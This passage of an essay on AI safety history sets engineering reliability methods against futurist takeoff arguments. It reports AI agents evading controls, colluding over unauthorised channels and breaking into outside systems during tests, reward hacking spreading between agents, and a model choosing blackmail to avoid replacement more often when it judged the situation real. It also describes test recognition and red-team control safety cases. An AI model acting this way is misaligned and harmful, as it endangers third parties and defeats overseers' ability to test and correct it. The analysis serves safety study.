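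Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated over attacking an outside company, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found the same susceptibility in experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An engineer who relied on several agents to restrain one another would face a common-cause failure, because the agents can spread misbehaviour to one another through messages.

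Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations while trying to complete simulated attacks. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

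Proponents of each of the three positions can cite these incidents. OpenAI's agents found flaws that the controls' designers had not known about, and set up a new message board within days of losing the first. This supports the claim that a capable agent will find what its designers missed. But Leveson's model fits much of what the people did. At OpenAI, one team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a security incident in July did not understand their significance. Monitors that might have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in were not running on these tests. At Anthropic, the people in charge had a wrong model of their own test environment. In both cases, feedback was missing or failed to reach someone who could act on it.

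OpenAI's incident is also a warning about Drexler's plan, although its agents were nothing like his specialists. The company had meant most agents to work alone, but they joined together on their own. Axios reported that researchers who studied the incident thought better security controls would not be enough to prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

Regulators have so far responded after incidents happened. The European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, though the decision could slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests. An airworthiness authority can forbid a flight test, but it is unclear whether the Commission can forbid a test inside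 an AI company.

### Models that recognise a test

Littlewood and Strigini's testing calculations are valid only if a program faces the same conditions in tests as in service and testers notice every failure. An agent that can tell when it is being tested may violate the first requirement even if the tasks are the same.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it takes the situation to be real and never when it takes it to be a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will observe a rate of

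(0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5%) = 0.5%

This is a tenth of the rate in service. More tests of the same kind would only measure the wrong number more precisely.

Anthropic researchers reported a difference of this kind in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Their model Claude Opus 4 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced by a newer system and could blackmail the executive responsible. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else about those runs may explain part of the gap.

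In the 2026 incidents, two models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for simulated ones. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, wrote early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was correct. A newer research model made the same assumption at first but stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that the systems were real and carried on. Anthropic cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Still, the incidents show that a test score can mislead in either direction, and that an agent that learns to treat tests as games may be dangerous when it mistakes a real system for a test.

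Engineers have dealt before with systems that behave differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. European regulators later added tests on public roads. The equivalent for AI is to monitor agents at work and make tests hard to tell from real tasks. However, people had written Volkswagen's software to cheat, and investigators could find the instructions in it, whereas a model can learn to tell tests from real tasks without anyone writing such instructions.

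It is also hard to notice every failure. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting a cheat. Efroni plants shortcuts in the tasks, and a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for the planted shortcuts, but not for any others.

### Lasting goals or faults of training

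Anthropic reported no evidence in its three incidents "of a model pursuing a goal of its own". It considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which an AI system's goals or behaviour don't match what its designers or users intend. OpenAI did call its agents' behaviour misaligned, and attributed it partly to training. Attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during one training run, which had rewarded them. Unauthorised communication had also increased, perhaps because the company had trained other agents to work in teams.

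Most of the evidence is easier to explain by habits that training teaches than by a lasting aim. Cheating varies greatly between models and, in Vaid's experiments, with what an agent has just seen. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. But a model that behaved better whenever it appeared to be supervised could show the same drop, so this result doesn't rule out a lasting aim.

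A habit can also spread until it is hard to distinguish from a goal. An Anthropic study in August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). According to recommendations from the AI evaluator METR, reported by The Decoder, outside researchers would need to rerun the models in similar situations, read full records and interview staff to find the cause of an incident. Ideally they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. A company's own published account cannot replace those experiments.

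Engineers can build some safeguards without knowing whether the reactor program has a lasting goal of producing output or a bad habit from training. A cut-off that the program cannot reach will protect the plant in either case. Repairing the program, however, depends on which it has. If it has a bad habit, engineers can change the reward, retrain it and look for improvement. If it has a lasting goal and recognises the tests, the same retraining may teach it to disable the alarm only when nobody is looking, and its test results would improve just as much. An owner therefore needs to know which it has before giving it control of the alarm on the basis of good test results.

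## Whether engineers can learn from failures or must succeed the first time

Engineers misled by tests usually learn of their mistake when a machine fails in service. Investigators find the cause, and designers change the next machine. Safety engineers try to find hazards beforehand, but much of what they know came from accidents. Futurists who expected a hard takeoff thought the first serious accident with a superhuman AI might kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

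### How accidents make machines safer

On 10 January 1954 a Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean and killed all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying its Comets while engineers changed dozens of things that might have caused the breakup. The Comets went back into service on 23 March, and another broke up on 8 April.

This time the British authorities withdrew the Comet's permission to carry passengers. Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights, until it burst after the equivalent of about 3,000. Metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads, had weakened the skin around openings such as windows. Manufacturers later tested cabins for fatigue more thoroughly and designed them so that a crack would not spread far.

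An investigation explains a single accident. Service history, the record of how a design behaves in use, shows how often a problem occurs, including when it hurts nobody. When a regulator revises its standards after an accident, manufacturers that never had that accident must apply the lesson too. Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours was based on an accident record.

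None of this works unless people survive the failures. Suppose a new technology has 30 serious flaws that engineers will discover only through accidents, and each accident has a 2% chance of being one from which nobody recovers. The chance of getting through all 30 is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

The technology must also change slowly enough for each lesson to apply. The cabin tested in the water tank had the same design as the ones that had broken up. If the manufacturer had introduced a new design every month, the investigators would have explained the failure of an aircraft that was no longer in use.

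Yudkowsky assumed in the *Titanic* exchange that AI would have no second generation of builders. A few months earlier, in May 2001, he had told the Extropians list that deliberately slowing the Singularity would not help much, except by giving programmers more time with an AI of nearly human ability. To an engineer, that exception is important because failures are still survivable during that period. In the same thread, Yudkowsky described the slow path as one on which AI reaches human level and then stays there for fifty years, and he dismissed it as silly. He left out a climb lasting several years, which would allow time for some accidents and repairs.

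### The dispute on SL4 in May 2003

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, wanted governments to regulate powerful learning machines. On 9 May 2003 he posted a critique of the Singularity Institute's plans, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), to the SL4 mailing list and a list about AGI. He objected to Yudkowsky's trust in the brightest researchers. He expected wealthy organisations to own the most powerful AIs and give them goals such as profit or military power. He thought only a public movement could stop this, by pressing for an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, much as governments restrain makers of dangerous cars and household chemicals.

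Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem was people doing it by accident. He listed six assumptions behind Hibbard's proposal and rejected them all. One was that government workers could look at an AI's design and tell whether it was safe. Yudkowsky did not think he could write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to write the guidelines themselves. Another assumption was that there would be no hard takeoff, but he worried about AIs that "go FOOM", his term for very rapid self-improvement. If AIs could not do this, and officials could understand the choices involved, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

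Hibbard denied holding several of the six assumptions, including that making AI safe would be easy. On official inspection, he pointed out that people already expected government workers to regulate the design and operation of nuclear power stations. He later added that regulators would not have to work out a design unaided, because its designers would have to satisfy them. Airworthiness authorities work the same way, and an inspector who cannot follow the argument for a design can reject the design. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a stronger argument against approving AI designs than against inspecting them, unless the inspectors don't realise that they have failed to understand. Yudkowsky did fear this of politicians, and wrote later that month that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows".

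Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AGI system called Novamente, tried to identify the source of the two men's disagreement. In a message of 23 May, which Hibbard quoted in his reply, Goertzel divided the list into people who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected a soft takeoff, in which true AI arrives gradually. A soft takeoff would leave room for regulation and careful peer review, which Hibbard was exploring. Much of what the Singularity Institute said was more relevant to a hard takeoff. Goertzel expected something in between and did not find that very reassuring.

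Hibbard accepted this as the key question. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, because no current research was making real progress on connecting words to sensory experience. He expected the Singularity to follow years or decades later, since a machine would need long experience to learn good judgement. He also thought regulation would do harm until some project achieved a breakthrough. Once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, he expected frightened voters to demand action. He conceded that if the change came too fast for that, regulation would be too late to matter. His plan therefore relied on a visible warning and enough time to act on it.

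On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enforceable detail, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Hibbard answered three days later, admitting that he had no practical experience of regulation. His draft regulation covered any machine that learned and could perform at least a set number of operations per second, which he guessed should be 10¹⁵. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only source of reward. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the program's output would supply the reward.

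Hibbard proposed two ways to enforce this. The stricter one would allow only a government project to build such machines, with exemptions for mundane uses. The other would also license private projects, but with inspectors embedded in their design teams. In both, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design. Powerful chips could contain a device that stopped them from working together in large clusters without an inspection certificate, and an international body like the one for nuclear energy would coordinate inspections.

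Hibbard's proposal is much closer to certification than anything Yudkowsky had proposed, and engineers could have improved the details. For example, a single high-end AI chip can now perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so a regulator would have had to keep revising the threshold. Hibbard expected surprises of this kind, and he listed the possibility of a project achieving human-level intelligence with a ten-thousandth of the computing power in his rule.

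Yudkowsky, as quoted by Hibbard, replied that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness could satisfy the rule by drugging people or by replacing them with enormous numbers of tiny mannequins. The rule would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the power to do this or calculated that it would lose the fight. This objection does not require a hard takeoff. Even if the AI improved slowly, inspectors would see years of good behaviour and then a first failure that they would not survive to learn from.

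Hibbard answered that only a crude machine would pursue immediate signs of happiness. He argued that an intelligent one would learn that people are happy when they have families, food, freedom and friends, and would work for their long-term happiness. He compared this to the way a baby's pleasure in warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. Yudkowsky later returned to the dispute in *Magical Categories*, where he described an AI that fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He quoted Hibbard's indignant response that a recogniser good enough for a superintelligence would not mistake these faces for people.

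But an AI may know what people mean and still pursue whatever earns the reward. Recent cases of agents tampering with the programs that scored their work support Yudkowsky on this point. Researchers caught those agents, though, and measured how often they cheated, so at least some misbehaviour appears while people can still survive it, as Hibbard's plan required.

Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, also asked whether the Singularity Institute meant to build its AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he wanted to know how it would enforce a Friendly design except through government. The question is a good one even if Yudkowsky was right about hard takeoff, because who approves the AI matters more when a single attempt is decisive.

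### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Seven years later, Goertzel set out his own disagreement with the Singularity Institute, where he had been director of research and was still an advisor. Some of its supporters had attacked a post about his AGI project, and one told him that going ahead without being completely sure it was safe amounted to mass murder. He responded in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who built advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety would very probably cause human extinction.

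Goertzel had not found a clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together from claims he had often heard:

- a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people;
- human values are so fragile that an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them;
- a hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it;
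- a hard takeoff that does not begin from a provably Friendly design will probably produce an AGI with no respect for people's right to exist.

He found the first claim reasonably plausible. He doubted the second because human values had already changed a great deal and taken many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright person. He expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no firm view of how a takeoff from an apparently friendly AGI would end.

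As part of that gradual approach, Goertzel wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He was more worried that malicious people would misuse the early systems than that one of them would rapidly become far more intelligent on its own.

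This is close to how engineers learn from prototypes and service history. Events so far support part of it, since AI assistants have been in wide use for several years and researchers have learned a great deal from their failures. But Goertzel's plan depended on early systems being a good guide to later ones. A robot butler cannot overpower its owner, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a machine that could do so would behave. His plan also relied on humanity stopping to make a joint decision, although he said in the same post that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress.

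### Succeeding at the first attempt

Engineers have often built new machines that worked the first time. The usual argument that a hard takeoff would require new safety methods therefore rests on a false premise, that established engineering needs repeated attempts. According to this argument, if AI rises far above human ability within days, its makers will get only one attempt, so established engineering cannot help them.

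*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, by a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a component that the physicist's former colleagues built for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test the component there beforehand, but it worked.

The engineers succeeded because they knew exactly what the component had to do and what conditions it would meet. They also had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. Teams doing this kind of work heat, cool, shake and irradiate the hardware, and they design the tests to produce large amounts of data instead of just a pass or fail. If a measurement differs from the model's prediction, the engineers have left something out, and they can look for it before launch.

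Engineers can still overlook a condition their design will face. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch. It reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, which made a number too large for the space the software allotted to it. The main and backup computers both shut down because they ran the same software. Nobody was hurt, and the next Ariane 5 flew the following year. Much of what space engineers know about parts and conditions came from failures like this, so a new probe benefits from many earlier attempts even though it gets only one itself.

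For AGI, most of that understanding is missing. The physicist imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written a specification for a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. The AGI would likewise be valuable because it did things its owners had not thought of, so they could not specify its actions in advance. They also could not reproduce the conditions it would work in, since other AGIs might already have transformed the world.

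A safety engineer might reply that the specification only has to say what the AGI must not do. The physicist answered that a capable AGI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. If it reliably obeyed the spirit of the list, a single rule against doing bad things would be enough, but nobody knows how to guarantee that either. This argument is convincing for a broad rule such as obeying the law, but less so for a narrow hazard that engineers can block physically, such as reactor pressure, which a relief valve limits.

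The physicist was arguing with Joshua Achiam, who later led OpenAI's work on mission alignment. In 2021 Achiam had called the rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. The physicist agreed that AGI would need those practices, at a minimum, for a system to work the first time in a new situation. But nobody yet knew how to apply them to an AGI's motives, and AI companies seemed to lack both the culture and the time to do so. An engineer on the York list would have concluded that nobody should build the system yet.

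On this view, it hardly matters whether AI improves suddenly or gradually, because at some point AGIs will for the first time be able to take power irreversibly, and no safe test can reproduce that situation. The physicist compared this to the fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Setting off a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, would not show that the full-sized one was safe. The Manhattan Project's physicists dealt with this fear by calculation, which they could trust because they understood the physics.

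The comparison goes too far in one respect, because small bombs would have let physicists check the measurements used in the calculation, and weaker AIs can help researchers check a theory of how motives change as ability grows. A slow rise in ability would also give researchers more time to develop that theory. So speed matters, though the demand for better understanding does not depend on it.

### How fast AI is improving

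METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of a task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's original chart had shown horizons doubling every four months, and the update found some abilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Over a year, a doubling every four months gives

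2^(12 ÷ 4) = 8

If a company spent a year investigating an incident, its newest models could by then handle tasks about eight times as long as those the model that failed could handle. That progress is too slow to be the hard takeoff Yudkowsky described, but very fast compared with aviation, where a design may fly for decades.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

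A program can check the answers to most of these tasks. Newsroom America reported that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends heavily on this sort of judgement, self-improvement could be slower than the horizons suggest.

The most direct evidence about self-improvement comes from METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic, described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

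Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In aviation, by contrast, the Warsaw investigators published their report, so Clive Leyman could recalculate the landing and find causes that others had missed.

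The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied heavily on METR's estimate when it shortened its forecasts, so its new forecast is not independent evidence for a speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group's record is also mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

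Data from other companies suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam argued that benchmarks favour tidy tasks over the messier work people do every day.

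Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Both statements can be true, because if research gets harder as the easier ideas run out, a lab may need a great deal of AI help just to keep up its old pace.

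Even if AI research advances very fast, its effects on the world might come slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. A hospital has to retrain staff and rewrite procedures before it can hand work to an AI, and if it does this gradually, it may discover problems while they are still small. Regulators would also have time to revise their standards, as they did after the Comet crashes.

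Slow adoption protects people from failures that spread through ordinary use, but it protects them less from failures that begin inside an AI company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had decided to use them. OpenAI could still investigate and publish what it found because the damage was limited. Whether the next such failure is also survivable depends more on what the agents can do and reach during a test than on how quickly hospitals adopt them.

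## How the disagreement shaped what AI safety came to mean

"AI safety" became the usual name for the subject, rather than Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" or the York engineers' "Intelligent Systems". The name came from the futurists' side, although "safety" was the engineers' word. An engineer who checks the braking software of a driverless train and a theorist who studies superintelligent agents may both say that they work on AI safety.

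### Where the name came from

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that Roman Yampolskiy coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in 2010, with "AI Safety" as its short form, and presented his ideas at a peer-reviewed conference the next year. Until then people had mostly used "machine ethics" or "Friendly AI". By 2016 the new name had spread to Carnegie Mellon University, OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute.

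Yampolskiy claimed only to have been the first to use the phrase in a peer-reviewed publication and to have made it popular. He allowed that someone might have used it informally before him. A footnote also mentions M. Rodd's article "Safe AI—is this possible?", published in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* in 1995. An engineering journal had therefore published the question, in nearly the same words, five years before the York debate. Rushby's report to NASA on the assurance of AI software came seven years before Rodd's article.

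Yampolskiy changed the standard for calling AI safe. An engineer calls an aircraft safe when the risk is acceptably low. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker thought this standard was good enough for AI with a narrow job, as it is for computer security, where the aim is to reduce the number of successful attacks. For a superintelligence they wanted no successful attacks at all, because a single failure might leave no chance of recovery. They also believed that every security system eventually fails, so they had set the field a goal they considered unreachable. They still recommended borrowing techniques from security and software verification, but not the usual practice of releasing nearly finished software to volunteers who report its faults.

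### Muehlhauser and the verification specialists

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, found the York debate in 2013 while researching a blog post. He posted the debate's opening question and Harper's account of the Warsaw accident online for others interested in AI risk. This is the clearest documented contact between the two groups, and it came 13 years after the debate. By then Yudkowsky had been writing about Friendly AI for more than a decade, and Yampolskiy and Fox had published their case for a new discipline, so the York debate cannot have led MIRI to its main positions.

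That year, Muehlhauser listed Harper's essay as further reading in his MIRI post *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. The post set out a view that he thought common among specialists. Testing gives some confidence in a system, but engineers can check it in more ways if they can see how it works. The most capable AI methods tend to be the hardest to see into. This suggested that people who wanted safe AI should put extra money into transparent methods and into ways of making opaque ones easier to understand.

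He had doubts about this view himself. A program with 200 hand-written rules may be easier to follow than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes. With 100,000 of each, nobody could follow either, but an engineer could still query the probabilistic network for the probability of a particular statement. Developers went on to build the leading AI systems from neural networks, an opaque method, so only the second half of the advice was much use to them. Research on understanding what happens inside neural networks has since become a large part of AI safety.

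The post also drew on John Fox, who worked on AI for medicine. Fox warned in 1993 that a formal guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate hazards, and that every standard safety method relies on designers predicting the conditions of use. In 2000, the year of the York debate, Fox and a colleague, Subrata Das, urged AI researchers to create an explicit "safety culture". Muehlhauser thanked Fox for comments on the post, so MIRI was not only reading the work of specialists in safe AI software but also getting advice from at least one of them.

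Muehlhauser then interviewed people who verified software for a living. In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, he described two "cultures". Most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to would build a system that worked and try to make it safe near the end. People who worked on safety-critical systems thought that strong guarantees generally required designing for safety from the start. The futurists at MIRI agreed with the safety engineers on this point.

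Gerwin Klein, who had led the team that verified the operating-system core seL4, strongly favoured starting verification early. In an interview published by MIRI, he said that checking a finished program costs far more and may reveal a serious problem too late to fix it. He accepted the term "post-mortem verification" for this. seL4 had only about 10,000 lines of code, compared with several million in Linux.

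Klein explained how a good design can make a proof practical. Suppose a device keeps a log that no other part of it may alter. In an ordinary system, an engineer would have to prove that every component able to write files leaves the log alone. The designer can instead put a small filter in front of the file system that rejects those components' attempts to write to the log. The engineer then has to verify only that the filter works and that nothing can bypass it. Klein's team saved effort in a similar way. They first proved that seL4's code matched a simpler description of it, and years later proved a security property from the description alone, with a twentieth of the effort the original proof took.

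Klein and Vassev agreed that engineers should prefer a definite proof and settle for a probability when they cannot get a proof. Klein added, following Rushby, that a proof makes it more likely that the design is right but does not protect against a part wearing out or someone dropping the machine into a volcano.

The specialists differed more over how much a designer has to foresee. Fox thought it unrealistic to expect a design team to predict all the circumstances of use, while Klein thought designers often did not need to. In his example, a driverless car does not have to identify an obstacle as an animal, debris or a small child, as long as it detects that something is in the way and reacts better than a person would. He also described a "simplex architecture", in which a simple, well-checked controller monitors a complex one and takes over if the vehicle leaves its safe limits. This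 is the same as the York engineers' second step, and Klein said it does not work for everything.

Muehlhauser asked Klein about machines that would have to reason through situations nobody had modelled. Klein considered such machines closer to science fiction than reality and found it hard to imagine regulators accepting them. He said that if someone did build a machine with truly unexpected behaviour, nobody could verify that it was safe, and people would have to treat it "more like you deal with people".

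That answer helped MIRI, because an expert in verification had said that his methods did not apply to its subject. But the answer was stronger than Klein's own examples justified. A programmer can prove that a strong chess program will make only legal moves, even though nobody can predict every move. Unexpected behaviour is a barrier to proof only when the safety requirement depends on the part that nobody can predict.

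### Autopilots and Mars probes

Muehlhauser also used engineering to explain MIRI's plans to sceptics. In *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Open Philanthropy's transcript of an October 2013 discussion, he and Yudkowsky answered questions from Holden Karnofsky, who advised charitable donors, and from two machine learning researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei.

Muehlhauser compared safe AI to autopilot software and to a robot bound for Mars. Engineers test some parts of such a robot, prove things about others, and add spare hardware in case of cosmic rays. Yudkowsky thought the comparison might help people who had never seen careful engineering, but that AI would be harder because a superintelligence would meet conditions nobody could have tested, and any change it made to its own program might permanently alter its purpose. Steinhardt also disliked the comparison, because a Mars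 robot works in an unusually simple place with, as he put it, "not that much stuff."

They then argued about how far to trust test results. Yudkowsky was willing to trust a test record if the next trial came from the same distribution as the earlier ones. He did not think any testing procedure could give even 90% confidence in a superintelligence, because its real situation would come from a different distribution. Littlewood and Strigini had attached the same condition to their calculations, though Yudkowsky did not mention them.

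Neither sceptic accepted that every part had to be built for safety from the start. Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people did beforehand, the later in a project they could apply it. Amodei asked whether a vision system that a company such as Google might build with statistical learning and no thought of AI safety would make a larger AI unsafe. Yudkowsky said that he would basically be happy to include a well-understood module that only supplied information, but he worried about modules that chose actions, especially actions that changed the system itself. So he too would have accepted parts that he did not fully trust, as long as the design limited what they could affect.

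### What Soares left to the engineers

Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser at MIRI, gave the engineers a definite place in the field. On December 31, 2015, he published *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, which compares building advanced AI to landing people on the Moon.

Safety engineers make sure that the rocket does not explode and that the crew can survive if something fails. Other people choose where to land, which Soares called target selection. For AI, this means deciding what to use a powerful system for. Alignment theory corresponds to working out a path to the chosen landing site. Soares used the term for research into how anyone could, even in principle, point a very capable AI at one chosen goal.

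Soares thought that alignment research was still at a stage like rocketry before the invention of calculus. Someone at that stage might ask how fast to fire a cannonball so that it would circle a perfectly round planet with no air. A rocket builder might find the question silly, since nobody plans to fire rockets from cannons, but a person who cannot answer it is not ready to aim at the Moon. Soares's equivalent question was how to program an enormously powerful computer, with internet access, money and an automated factory, to reliably make as much diamond as possible. He thought that people who could answer it would have solved a large share of the alignment problem, though they would still have to find a better goal than diamond.

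This left the engineers with the work of making AI software easier to inspect, helping it fail gracefully on hostile input, and building security measures and early warnings. Soares called such work indispensable and inseparable from making AI more capable. In aerospace, he wrote, safety is part of ordinary engineering and doesn't rely on committees of ethicists overseeing engineers.

In aerospace, an outside certifier can also refuse to let an aircraft fly. Soares kept the engineers' techniques but left out the certifier, as Yudkowsky had in 2001.

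Soares noted that Yampolskiy used "AI safety engineering" for research that included some of what MIRI called alignment. In 2016, "safety engineering" could therefore refer either to the search for provably safe superintelligence or to the practical work that Soares distinguished from it.

Soares's division resembles Harper's earlier one between building a program correctly and knowing which behaviour would be safe, but there is no evidence that it came from York. A 2014 MIRI article had already drawn a similar line between research on verifying that a system meets its requirements and research on what the requirements should be. MIRI chose the second, partly because far fewer people were working on it. The article cites Rushby but not Harper's essay. It gives its own reason for going beyond ordinary software methods, which is that a program may choose actions because they make it look safe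 to inspectors.

Machine learning researchers soon gave the name a more practical meaning. In 2016, Amodei, Steinhardt and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) credits with setting the field's early technical agenda. The 2016 paper dealt with "unintended and harmful behavior" caused by the poor design of real AI systems, a subject an engineer would call accident prevention. Amodei and Steinhardt had spent an afternoon in 2013 arguing against MIRI's view that safety had to come first, but whether that argument influenced the paper is unknown.

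### Safety cases for frontier AI

By 2024, safety engineers were advising AI companies directly. That November, the British government's AI Safety Institute held a conference in Berkeley on the safety frameworks of companies building the most advanced models. Bloomfield and Rushby contributed a paper on what those companies could learn from the engineering of critical systems. They advocated assurance cases, a broader name for safety cases. They were concerned that companies drew the boundary of the system too narrowly, said too little about which risks were tolerable, and had no theory for predicting the models' behaviour well enough. Harper had told the York list in 2000 that such a theory was missing.

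In a paper a few months earlier, Bloomfield and Rushby had distinguished two approaches. Engineers can try to make the AI itself trustworthy, or they can trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that they understand. Bloomfield and Rushby preferred the second approach, which they called the dependability perspective, but accepted that many of these systems need AI themselves to perceive the world.

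In January 2025, researchers at the British institute and at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI, applied the idea to an agent that might work against its makers. *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, describes a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent internally and has to show that the agent will not smuggle out sensitive data. A "red team" of testers builds versions of the agent that try to do so in a copy of the company's systems. The argument rests on three claims: that the red team brought out the agent's full ability, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the company has been cautious in using the test results to predict what will happen in real use.

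The form of this argument comes from safety engineering, and the assumption that the machine may be an opponent is the futurists'. It also has the old problem of numbers. Suppose that the red team makes 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail. By the reasoning that Littlewood and Strigini used, the company could then be 95% confident only that fewer than about one attempt in 330 would succeed:

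(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

That may be good enough if the agent rarely tries. The test does not show how often it would try.

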